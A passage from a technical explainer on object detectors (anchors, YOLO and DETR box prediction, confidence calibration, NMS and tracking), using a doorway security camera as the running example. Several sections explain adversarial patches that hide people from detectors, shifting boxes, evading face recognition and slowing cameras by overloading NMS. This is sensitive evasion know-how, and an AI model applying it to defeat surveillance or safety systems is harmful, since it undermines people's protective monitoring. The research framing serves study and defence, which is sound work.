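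Training on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings raised that figure to 81%. A Faster R-CNN detector improved from 70.7% to 75.1% mean AP when its backbone had trained on both normal and repainted pictures. With a backbone trained only on repainted pictures, it scored 70.6%, so a stronger preference for shape was not enough to improve detection.

Later work found problems with the test pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture a picture showed. When convolutional networks could choose from their full list of classes, they named the shape correctly only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. On cleaner pictures that showed one cue at a time, and with a different scoring method, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no preference.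 However, these pictures came from 20 classes that the team chose for their distinctive shapes or textures, so they are better evidence of what a network can use than of what it relies on in an ordinary street scene.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into nine squares and shuffling them, and local shape by using 36 squares instead. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges. The last column shows CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions.

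| Share of normal accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine squares shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| 36 squares shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

On these figures, the older ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and better training greatly reduces that dependence. But shuffling 36 squares may destroy more useful information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by comparing changes that made the categories about equally hard to tell apart. All five convolutional networks then lost more accuracy from blurring the picture to remove texture than from bending it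 to disrupt shape.

That result is also inconclusive, because blurring weakens shape as well as texture. In the team's own check, one measure of how well shape survived fell to 0.57 of its normal value. The correction also relies on a hand-built measure of category information, which may not match what the networks use. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since an eye or a patch of fur can count as local shape or as texture depending on the test. The studies agree more on the narrower claim that ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on small-scale detail and can often still recognize objects when the overall outline is disrupted.

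Newer models can make more use of an object's overall shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, by arranging the same 16 squares in different ways. A model passed a pair only if it named both pictures correctly. Two vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, had almost the same accuracy on normal photographs, but the one trained on class labels passed 24% of the pairs and the one trained on images with text passed 78%. The type of training clearly matters, but a camera's data sheet is unlikely to mention it.

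### Patterns that break up the body

These studies give little support to the popular idea that patterned clothing might hide someone from a camera by breaking up the outline of the body. Most detectors have no outline step to defeat, and even the older ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when shuffling nine large squares of the image disrupted the outline. Clothing also leaves the head, hands and general arrangement of the body largely as they were. This is an inference, because the studies tested classifiers on pictures of single objects, not detectors on people in unusual clothes, but the results for both old and new networks support it.

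Distance weakens the idea further. At 10 metres, the person in the earlier example is 54 pixels tall in the detector's input, so each pixel covers about 3 centimetres of cloth. If the resizing method averages pixels, stripes much narrower than that blend into an even tone.

Bold patterns could still cause some errors. A strong line across the chest might pull the edge of a mask inwards or make a box fit badly, even if the detector still reports a person. Clothing that matches the background is more promising because it removes contrast that many features depend on. An adversarial patch doesn't have to hide any part of the outline, so tests of such patches on clothing are not tests of camouflage.

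## How candidate boxes are placed and fitted

A mask head requires a box, and the detector has to place its boxes without being given the number of objects in the picture. Designs differ mainly in whether they start from a set of reference boxes, the cells of a grid, or a fixed number of empty slots.

### Anchors

The reference boxes are called anchors. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine at every position of the feature grid: a square, a tall rectangle and a wide one, each in three sizes. A picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 60 × 40 positions, and so about 21,600 anchors.

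For each anchor, a small network outputs a score for whether it contains any kind of object, and four numbers that move and resize it. Many of the resulting boxes overlap heavily, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) cuts them to about 2,000. The 300 with the highest scores go to a second stage, which classifies the object in each box and adjusts the box again.

If x_a is the centre of the anchor and w_a its width, the network's outputs t_x and t_w give the new centre and width:

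- x = x_a + t_x w_a
- w = w_a exp(t_w)

Take an anchor centred at 190 with a width of 160, and outputs of 0.0625 and 0.223:

- x = 190 + 0.0625 × 160 = 200
- w = 160 × exp(0.223) = 160 × 1.25 = 200

That is the centre and width of box A, the detector's box around the dog. The vertical position and height are calculated the same way. Because the formula multiplies t_x by the anchor's width, an output of 0.0625 moves the centre 10 pixels here but would move it 32 pixels for an anchor 512 pixels wide. The exponential keeps the width positive whatever the network outputs.

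Using 300 proposals on an older test set, Ren and colleagues measured a mean AP of 56.8% with these adjustments to the anchors and 52.1% without them.

In training, an anchor counts as an example of an object if its IoU with the object's true box is above 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. An anchor whose IoU is below 0.3 for every object counts as background, and the rest are not used in training. If the anchor above is square and vertically centred on the dog, its IoU with the dog's true box is 0.64, so it would count as an example of the dog only if no other anchor had a higher IoU. Its target for t_x would then be (210 − 190) / 160 = 0.125. The network predicted 0.0625, half the target, so box A is ten pixels too far to the left.

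### Training for a better fit

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Faster R-CNN's box loss compares the four outputs with their targets. Many later detectors use a loss based on IoU, and the simplest version is 1 − IoU. For box A, this loss is 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Moving the box one pixel to the right would lower the loss to 0.086, so training adjusts the weights to shift the box that way.

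An IoU loss accounts for the object's size. A ten-pixel error on a face 20 pixels wide gives an IoU of 200 / 600 = 0.33 and a loss of 0.67, seven times the loss for the dog.

With the simple version, the loss doesn't show which way to move a predicted box that doesn't overlap its target, because IoU is 0 however far apart the two boxes are. Generalised IoU (GIoU) fixes this by drawing the smallest rectangle around both boxes and subtracting from IoU the fraction of that rectangle that neither box covers. For two 200-pixel squares side by side with a gap of 100 pixels, the rectangle covers 100,000 pixels and the boxes cover 80,000, so GIoU is 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. With a gap of 300 pixels it is −0.43, so moving the boxes closer together raises GIoU.

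According to *RT-DETRv3* (2024), the fast detector RT-DETR combines GIoU with L1 loss, the absolute difference between coordinates. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026) lists a different variant for YOLOv8 to YOLOv13, CIoU, which also penalises the distance between the boxes' centres and differences in their shape.

### A box from every grid cell

YOLO detectors skip the second stage and predict boxes and classes together in one pass. Several early versions used anchors, but recent ones predict a box directly from each grid cell. For a 640-pixel input, YOLO26 uses three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The grids have 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in total, and each cell produces one candidate. With COCO's 80 classes, each candidate has four box numbers and 80 class scores, so the dense output for one frame is 705,600 numbers.

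The box numbers are the distances from the centre of the cell to the four sides of the box, measured in cells. One 32-pixel cell near the middle of the dog is centred at (208, 304). A distance of 3.375 cells to the left is 108 pixels, which puts the left side of box A at x = 100. Distances of 3.25 cells up, 2.875 to the right and 3 down give the other three sides.

From YOLOv8 on, the network predicted each distance using 16 steps, from 0 to 15 cells. The largest cells are 32 pixels wide, so no side could be more than 15 × 32 = 480 pixels from the centre. This limit can cut off a person close to the camera when the input is larger than usual. In YOLO26, Jocher and colleagues removed the steps so that the network outputs each distance directly. In a controlled test, this raised AP for large objects by 1.0 point at an input size of 640 pixels and by 2.2 points at 1,280.

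Very small objects have the opposite problem. Training normally considers only cells whose centres lie inside the true box, and the centres in the finest grid are 8 pixels apart. The face at 10 metres in the earlier example is five pixels wide, so it can fall between the centres and contribute nothing to training. When YOLO26's training procedure chooses cells, it treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as if it were 16 pixels long, but it still fits the box to the object's true size. In one test, this raised AP for small objects slightly, from 29.0 to 29.6.

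### Slots and one-to-one matching

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, which starts with a fixed number of queries instead of anchors or a grid of candidates. *MDETR* (2021) describes these queries as slots for the model to fill with objects. Each query is a list of numbers that the network updates in several rounds by combining it with information from the picture and the other queries. At the end, every query yields a box and a class, or the label "no object". The detector therefore cannot report more objects than it has queries.

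In training, the procedure pairs each real object with exactly one prediction. It gives every possible pair a cost, which is low when the class and the box are both nearly right, and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total. Suppose the doorway contains just the dog and the cardboard box, and there are three queries:

| Cost of pairing | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
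| Cardboard box | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Query 1 is the best match for both objects. Matching it to the dog leaves query 3 for the cardboard box, for a total of 1.0. Matching it to the cardboard box and query 2 to the dog lowers the total to 0.7, so training uses those pairs and teaches query 3 to output "no object". A second query that boxed the dog would also be taught to output "no object", so the model learns to avoid duplicates and DETR can do without NMS. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) says the model avoids duplicates because queries exchange information.

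The original queries were the same for every picture. RT-DETR, from *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023), instead starts from the boxes predicted for the 300 most promising features of the current picture. Improving how those features are chosen raised AP from 47.9 to 48.7.

One-to-one matching gives the network little to learn from, since each dog supplies only one good example per picture. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaced it in a DETR-type model with one-to-many training, which uses overlap to match several candidates to the same dog during training and relies on NMS to remove the extra detections afterwards. Both accuracy and training speed improved considerably.

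YOLO26 has a one-to-many head, which learns from up to ten candidates per object, and a one-to-one head, which learns from a single candidate per object. The one-to-many head's share of the loss weight falls from 80% early in training to 10% by the end. The finished model can produce either the 8,400 raw candidates, which need NMS, or at most 300 final detections, which need only a confidence threshold.

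Ultralytics' current guide gives YOLO26's one-to-many head with NMS as the default because it is slightly more accurate, although Jocher and colleagues call the NMS-free head the default. The NMS-free output is also unavailable in several formats for small chips, including Google's Edge TPU, where the software falls back to the dense output. So a camera with YOLO26 may well still run NMS, which an attacker could try to overload.

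### Accuracy and speed against rivals

DEIM, a descendant of DETR that works without NMS, is the closest rival in Ultralytics' own comparison. The table gives AP on COCO and milliseconds per image on an Nvidia T4, a data-centre graphics card.

| Size | YOLO26 with NMS | YOLO26 without NMS | DEIM | YOLO26 time | DEIM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 48.6 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 53.1 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
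| Large | 55.0 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Extra large | 57.5 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 11.8 | 12.9 |

The headline comparison uses accuracy scores with NMS, which put YOLO26 ahead of DEIM at every size but the smallest, but its times probably exclude NMS. If both models run without NMS, DEIM is more accurate at three of the four sizes and YOLO26 is faster at all four. The accuracy differences are small, and the comparison omits RF-DETR, another current competitor.

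On an ordinary processor rather than a T4, YOLO26n is up to 43% faster than its predecessor, YOLO11n. Chakrabarty credits the removal of NMS, but that seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the simpler box outputs alone cut YOLO11n's computation by about 20%.

### Boxes from words

An open-vocabulary detector accepts a description instead of working from a fixed class list, so the owner of the doorway camera could type "cardboard box", which is not a COCO class. YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, turns the phrase into a list of numbers and compares it with the features of each candidate. The boxes still come from the grid, and only the naming changes. The owner can also supply an example picture instead of a phrase. With text prompts, the largest model scores 40.6 AP on LVIS, a test with many rare classes, and the smallest scores 24.7.

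Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in text, write the box as part of the answer. A model asked to find the dog might return "100, 200, 300, 400". Some models use a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of pixels. On that scale, the same box in a 640-by-640-pixel frame is roughly 156, 312, 469, 625. Software that confuses the two will draw the box in the wrong place.

These coordinates often come without a score, so a confidence threshold can't be applied to them. The model assigns probabilities to the digits it writes, but those measure how likely the text is, not how well the box fits. Ordinary text training also treats each digit as right or wrong, so when the correct value is 100, it may penalise 900 no more than 200. An IoU loss would penalise the larger error more, as long as the box with the smaller error still overlapped the correct box.

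### Attacks on the position of a box

A detector's box can move, shrink or stretch while the class stays correct and the score stays high. With anchors, changing t_w from 0.223 to −0.470 halves the width of box A. The effect depends on how the camera's software uses the box. For example, an alert rule might treat the bottom edge of the box as the person's feet. If a box that should end at row 400 shrinks to the head and chest and ends at row 300, the software places the person 100 pixels higher in the picture, perhaps outside the guarded area. Moving a box to a chosen position is probably harder than spoiling its fit, because four outputs have to change together and neighbouring candidates still cover the object.

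Most attacks on location aim instead to make the object vanish. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten patch attacks, seven of which lower only the scores. Suppose the best box around a person scores 0.90 and a poorer one, around the head and shoulders, scores 0.40. Normally NMS might delete the poorer box. But if a patch lowers the best box's score to 0.20, below the threshold, the poorer box survives and the camera still reports a person.

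Lowering only the IoU also fails, because the scores stay high. In a pilot test, Cao and colleagues reduced the IoU to about 0.6, but the attack did not succeed on any image.

Their attack, P3A, uses a loss that multiplies three numbers for each of the strongest candidates: the probability that the box holds an object, the score for "person", and the IoU with the largest person in the picture. Optimising the patch lowers the highest of these products. A candidate with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 gives 0.73, and one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.17, so the optimisation targets whichever box is still both confident and well placed. When the team compared versions of the loss, the full product worked best.

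They also changed how to count success. The usual measure treats a person as hidden if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5, even when a smaller box covers the whole upper body. Their strict measure requires that no box touch the person. On one set of photographs of people, P3A patches trained on YOLOv3 hid 60% of people from other detectors by the usual measure, compared with 40% for T-SEA, an earlier attack that lowers only scores. By the strict measure, the two were almost equal, at 27% and 26%. On COCO pictures, P3A was ahead by the usual measure but 7 points behind by the strict one.

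P3A did better on high-resolution driving pictures, which it was designed for. The next table gives strict success rates, averaged over eight sets of pictures for the first three detectors. The attacker trained all the patches on YOLOv2, without access to the detectors under test.

| Detector | Random pattern | T-SEA | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 32% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 26% | 47% |
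| SSD | 18% | 35% | 50% |
| YOLOv8 | – | 32% | 38% |
| YOLO11 | – | 40% | 45% |
| RT-DETRv2 | – | 33% | 42% |

The random pattern does so well partly because an image counts as a success if even one person in it goes undetected, which happens easily in a crowd. Against YOLOv5, the optimised patch scores only 14 points higher than the random pattern. The loss doesn't account for all of P3A's gain over T-SEA, since P3A also trains on padded pictures that make people smaller relative to the frame. RT-DETRv2's result falls between those of YOLOv8 and YOLO11, so one-to-one matching gives no obvious protection or weakness here.

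In a road test, a person stood still with a patch on an A4 sheet while a car approached at about 7 kilometres an hour. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and old model, did not detect the person for 2.30 seconds, compared with 0.30 seconds for T-SEA. The gap came within the last few metres, where the sheet fills much of the view. For the 4K security camera in the earlier example, the same sheet at 10 metres would be about seven pixels wide in the detector's input, too small to show much of a pattern.

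## What a confidence score measures

Most attacks that hide an object work by lowering its confidence score. That score starts as a logit, the raw number that the head outputs for each class. A logit can be negative and has no upper limit, so a fixed formula, either softmax or sigmoid, converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

### From logits to scores

Softmax makes the classes compete. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose one candidate box on the doorstep has these logits:

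| Class | Logit | e to that power | Softmax score | Sigmoid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 54.6 | 54.6 / 63.0 = 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Cardboard box | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 / 63.0 = 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Face | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 63.0 = 0.02 | 0.50 |

Softmax scores add up to 1, so without a class for background, a bare wall would have to count as a dog, a box or a face. Faster R-CNN has a background class, and DETR's "no object" label serves the same purpose.

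Sigmoid scores each class separately, as 1 / (1 + e^−logit). A logit of 2.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.11) = 0.90, a logit of 0 gives 0.50 and a logit of −2.2 gives 0.10. All the scores can be high at once, or all low for a bare wall, so the model doesn't need a background class. Ultralytics' YOLO models use sigmoid.

The choice between softmax and sigmoid affects what an attacker has to change. If a pattern raises the cardboard box's logit from 2 to 6, the dog's softmax score falls from 0.87 to 0.12, although its logit is still 4. Its sigmoid score stays at 0.98. Even with sigmoid scores, software that keeps only the highest-scoring class for each bounding box would print "cardboard box". But to make a sigmoid detector miss the dog, the attacker has to lower the dog's own logit.

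### One score or two

Older YOLO models calculated a confidence score by multiplying two values. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version, which gave each box an objectness value. Training pushed this value towards the box's IoU with a real object, or towards 0 if there was no object. The model also predicted the probability of each class, assuming that there was an object. An objectness of 0.9 and a dog probability of 0.8 gave a final score of 0.72.

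According to Ultralytics' *Understand Object Detection*, YOLO26 uses a single score for both whether there is an object and whether it belongs to the class. It has no separate objectness value.

In the older design, an attacker can lower every class's score at once by lowering objectness. If objectness drops to 0.2, no class can score above 0.2, and a threshold of 0.25 removes the box whatever it contains. With a single score per class, the attacker has to lower "dog" without leaving "cat" above the threshold. That seems to be a small obstacle in practice, since the P3A patches hid people from YOLO11, which uses a single score per class, at least as often as from YOLOv5, which multiplies objectness by a class score.

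### Right nine times in ten?

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90 of every 100 detections scoring 0.90 are correct. Neither formula guarantees this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated. The average confidence of a small network from 1998 was close to its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was far above its accuracy. A likely reason is that a large network eventually labels almost every training picture correctly and can then reduce its loss only by raising its confidence.

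Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts detections into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share that is correct, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Here is an invented set of 100 "dog" detections:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 40 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
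| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a detector's confidence scores and its accuracy, weighted by the share of detections in each score range. For this detector, ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.15. When it gives a detection a score of 0.90, it is right about seven times in ten.

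Some of the measured gap may come from the test set. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people mark every visible object in COCO's 5,000 validation pictures. This produced 51,487 objects, 40% more than the original 36,781. Many of the additions were small, partly hidden or in dense groups. A detector that finds one of these with a score of 0.90 is right, but the detection counts as a false alarm under the original labels, which makes the detector look overconfident.

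Post-processing, the clean-up after the network runs, also affects whether scores are too high or too low. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's scores for objects were too low before this step and too high after it.

### Measures that count box fit

D-ECE, the version of ECE for detectors, compares scores with precision, which depends on the IoU pass mark. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced D-ECE, also groups boxes by position and size, because a detector can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in one part of the image. People usually enter a security camera's view at an edge, where, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), calibration is generally worse than in the middle.

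D-ECE does not measure how well a box fits once it has passed the IoU threshold. Localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), from *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If the 14 correct boxes in the top bin above have an average IoU of 0.80, the target is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.34.

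In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) dropped the pass mark. Their measure, LaECE0, compares the score with the IoU itself, so box A, which has an IoU of 0.90 with the dog, should ideally score 0.90. They also showed that a calibration figure can depend heavily on which low-scoring boxes the tester leaves out. Of five detectors, the one with the worst D-ECE at a score cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7.

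### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, chosen on labelled pictures that the detector did not train on. With T = 2, the softmax logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the dog's score falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

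Temperature scaling works less well on sigmoid scores, because dividing a logit by a T above 1 always moves the score towards 0.5. In the table above, T = 2.6 would correctly lower 0.90 to 0.70, but it would also raise 0.30 to 0.42, even though only 20% of those detections are right. Platt scaling also adds a shift. Multiplying each logit by 0.72 and then subtracting 0.70 changes the four average scores to 0.21, 0.33, 0.48 and 0.71, which lowers the ECE from 0.15 to about 0.015.

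Kuzucu and colleagues corrected the scores of 14 detectors with a third method, isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The detectors' calibration error (LaECE0) ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 points before the correction and from 6.7 to 8.9 after it. Their accuracy was almost unchanged.

A correction like this makes a score easier to interpret, but it doesn't help the detector find more objects. If it applies the same rising curve to all classes, the detections stay in the same order, and a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores accepts the same boxes as a threshold of 0.73 on the raw ones. It doesn't protect against attacks either, because it describes the average over ordinary pictures, not an attacker's pictures.

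### Fog, night and unfamiliar objects

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in other conditions. The table gives AP for three of them at a pass mark of 0.5.

| Detector | AP, clear | AP, fog | AP, night | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
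| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

At night, YOLO11m loses half its average precision while its calibration slightly improves. This is possible because expected calibration error covers only the boxes a detector returns, not the objects it misses. For people, precision hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.74, but recall falls from 0.55 to 0.36. A camera's scores can therefore be well calibrated at night even when it misses most of the people in view.

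The differences between the three designs are harder to interpret. Including many boxes with near-zero scores pulls ECE towards zero, because almost all of those boxes are wrong, so the figures are comparable only if the score cut-offs match. DETR's low AP in clear weather also suggests that its training went badly.

A correction made on clear pictures can still work in fog. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a DETR-type model on street scenes with artificial fog, and isotonic regression reduced its calibration error (LaECE0) from 18.5 to 10.0 points. But on everyday photographs from a different collection, the same method raised the error from 16.4 to 17.2. Rare classes were also a problem. On LVIS, which has about 1,000 classes, the error stayed near 17 points even after correction.

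*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, reports that confidence scores can become too high or too low in those conditions, and that they are difficult to correct without labelled pictures from the new setting. Objects outside the class list are even harder to handle, because the detector should give them a low score for every class but may never have been trained on anything like them. A detector can also give a high score to a wrong label for a familiar object, as with the blurred car that one took for a person.

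### From a score to a decision

Raising the confidence threshold removes real objects as well as false alarms. Ultralytics shows this with a street photograph of a bus and four people. At a threshold of 0.10, YOLO26n returns seven boxes, including a duplicate box for one person and a mislabeled road sign. At 0.25 and 0.50, it returns only the five real objects. At 0.75, it loses a person who is cut in half by the edge of the picture and scores 0.65.

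Real test sets are less tidy. In a comment on its documentation, an Ultralytics employee worked out these approximate figures for a user's detector of cracks in brick walls:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

For every 100 real cracks, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.05 found six more of them but added about 52 false alarms, roughly nine for each extra crack. About one crack in 20 had no usable box at any threshold.

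How many false alarms are too many depends on how serious a miss is. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) use this to set a threshold in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. Let λ be the number of false alarms the system's owner would accept to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box is real. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p misses on average, which the owner considers as bad as λp false alarms. The owner should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1 / (1 + λ). The threshold is 0.25 for λ = 3, which is also Ultralytics' default, and 0.10 for λ = 9.

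The rule requires calibrated probabilities. For the overconfident dog detector above, a raw score of about 0.37 corresponds to a probability of 0.25, so an owner with λ = 3 should set the threshold at about 0.37. Thresholds also don't transfer between models. In *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026), the best thresholds for two open-vocabulary detectors on the same test were 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World.

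At night, there may be no good confidence threshold. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold for YOLOv8x at which it missed at most 20% of objects on clear days. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The detector gave 11% to 18% of objects no matching box, even at a score of 0.001.

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up on a camera that runs all day. At 30 frames a second, it processes 2,592,000 frames a day. If one frame in 100,000 contains a false "person", the camera makes about 26 false detections a day, which may outnumber the real visitors to a quiet doorway. Requiring a detection to last two seconds removes isolated errors but does much less against a coat on a hook that looks like a person in every frame.

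### How far a logit has to fall

Suppose the dog's logit is 2.2 and an adversarial pattern lowers it to −0.8. The score then drops from 0.90 to 0.31. A camera with a threshold of 0.25 still reports the dog, but one with a threshold of 0.5 does not.

The last column shows the change an attacker needs to reach the threshold, starting from a patch of empty doorstep with a "person" logit of −5, or a score of 0.007.

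| Threshold | Logit at threshold | Fall needed to hide the dog | Rise needed to invent a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.9 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | −1.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

A low threshold makes it harder to hide real objects and easier to fabricate false ones. The person at the edge of the street photograph has a score of 0.65, which is a logit of about 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, lowering the logit by that amount would remove the detection. Objects that are already small, dark or partly hidden are the easiest to hide from the detector because their scores tend to be low.

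These figures are for a single candidate, but the scores of neighbouring candidates must also fall below the threshold for the object to be missed. A published success rate means little unless the threshold used is also reported. Someone who can change the camera's settings can raise the threshold instead of lowering the scores.

### Two scores for a face

Face recognition adds a second score. The detection score rates only whether a box contains a face. If that score passes the threshold, another network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and the system compares that list with a stored one to calculate a similarity score.

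A common measure is cosine similarity, which scales each list to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Lists that point in unrelated directions give about 0. The software returns the closest stored name if its similarity passes a separate match threshold.

| Threshold | Set too low | Set too high |
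|---|---|---|
| Detection | Posters and patterned walls go on to the matcher | Real faces never reach the matcher |
| Match | Strangers get a known person's name | Known people come back as "no match" |

A face can have a detection score of 0.99 and match no stored face. Neither the detection score nor the match score is the probability that the name is right. That probability also depends on how many stored faces the software searches. Suppose the match threshold wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of faces from different people. With 1,000 stored faces, each stranger has about a 1% chance of matching someone, so if 500 strangers pass the camera each day, the software will give about five of them a wrong name.

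Someone who wants to stay anonymous can succeed by lowering either the detection score or the similarity score. To pass as a particular person, an attacker has to keep the detection score high and raise the similarity to that person's stored face above the match threshold.

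## Removing duplicate boxes and tracking objects

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) and tracking both take longer when they receive more boxes, so an attacker can slow a camera down just by changing what it sees.

### Deleting duplicates

NMS works on the candidate boxes that pass the confidence threshold:

1. Sort the boxes by score.
2. Accept the box with the highest score.
3. Delete every other box of the same class whose IoU with the accepted box is above a set limit.
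4. Go back to step 2 with the boxes that are left, and stop when there are none.

Take three "dog" boxes. A is (100, 200, 300, 400) with a score of 0.90, B is (120, 210, 320, 410) with 0.75, and C is (200, 200, 400, 400) with 0.60. NMS accepts A first and compares the other two with it, here with a limit of 0.5:

| Pair | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 180 × 190 = 34,200 | 45,800 | 0.75 | B deleted |
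| A and C | 100 × 200 = 20,000 | 60,000 | 0.33 | C stays |

C is now the highest-scoring box left, so NMS accepts it as a second dog. NMS doesn't check whether a second dog exists. The doorway has only one dog, so C is a false alarm.

NMS can also delete the box around a real dog. Suppose a second dog stands partly behind the first, and the detector gives it a box at (150, 200, 350, 400) with a score of 0.85. Its IoU with A is 30,000 / 50,000 = 0.60, so NMS deletes it and the camera reports one dog. A limit of 0.7 would keep the second dog's box and still remove B, but at 0.8 B would remain as a duplicate. No single limit suits both sparse and crowded scenes. A person who walks close behind someone else may be left out of the count for the same reason, without using any adversarial pattern.

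### Linking boxes across frames

A typical tracker stores an identity number, a position and a speed for each object it follows. In every new frame, it predicts where each object should be, matches the predictions to the new boxes for the best overall fit, and updates the stored values. Unmatched boxes start new tracks.

Suppose the dog's last box was A and the dog is moving right at 6 pixels a frame. The tracker predicts (106, 200, 306, 400). The next frame contains boxes at (110, 200, 310, 400) and (200, 200, 400, 400), which have IoUs of 0.96 and 0.36 with the prediction, so the tracker gives the first box the dog's number. The prediction matters more after a gap. If the detector misses the dog for 20 frames, the dog moves 120 pixels, and its new box has an IoU of only 0.25 with the old one. A prediction that kept moving at the dog's speed still overlaps the new box closely.

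*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two rules that most trackers of this type share. The tracker confirms a new track only after the detector finds the object in several frames in a row, which removes brief false alarms. It keeps a lost track for a set number of frames before deleting it. Ultralytics' default is 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames a second, so a person whom the detector misses for half a second keeps the same ID number when detected again.

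This makes it hard to hide someone the camera is already following. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites earlier work in which an attack on the detector might need a success rate above 98% to change the tracker's result. As a rough illustration, if an attack hides a person in 90% of frames, independently each time, it has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of hiding them for 30 frames in a row. At 98%, the chance is 55%. Real errors tend to come in runs, so the true figures will differ.

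However, requiring several successive detections before confirming a track helps someone who is hidden from the moment they enter the view. If the tracker needs three detections in a row and the attack hides the person in 90% of frames, any three successive frames have a one in a thousand chance of confirming the track.

A misplaced box can disrupt tracking for longer than a missing one. If an attack shifts the dog's box for a few frames, the tracker calculates the wrong speed and its predictions drift away from the dog. The next correct box may then start a new track with a new number.

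### Boxes too small to overlap

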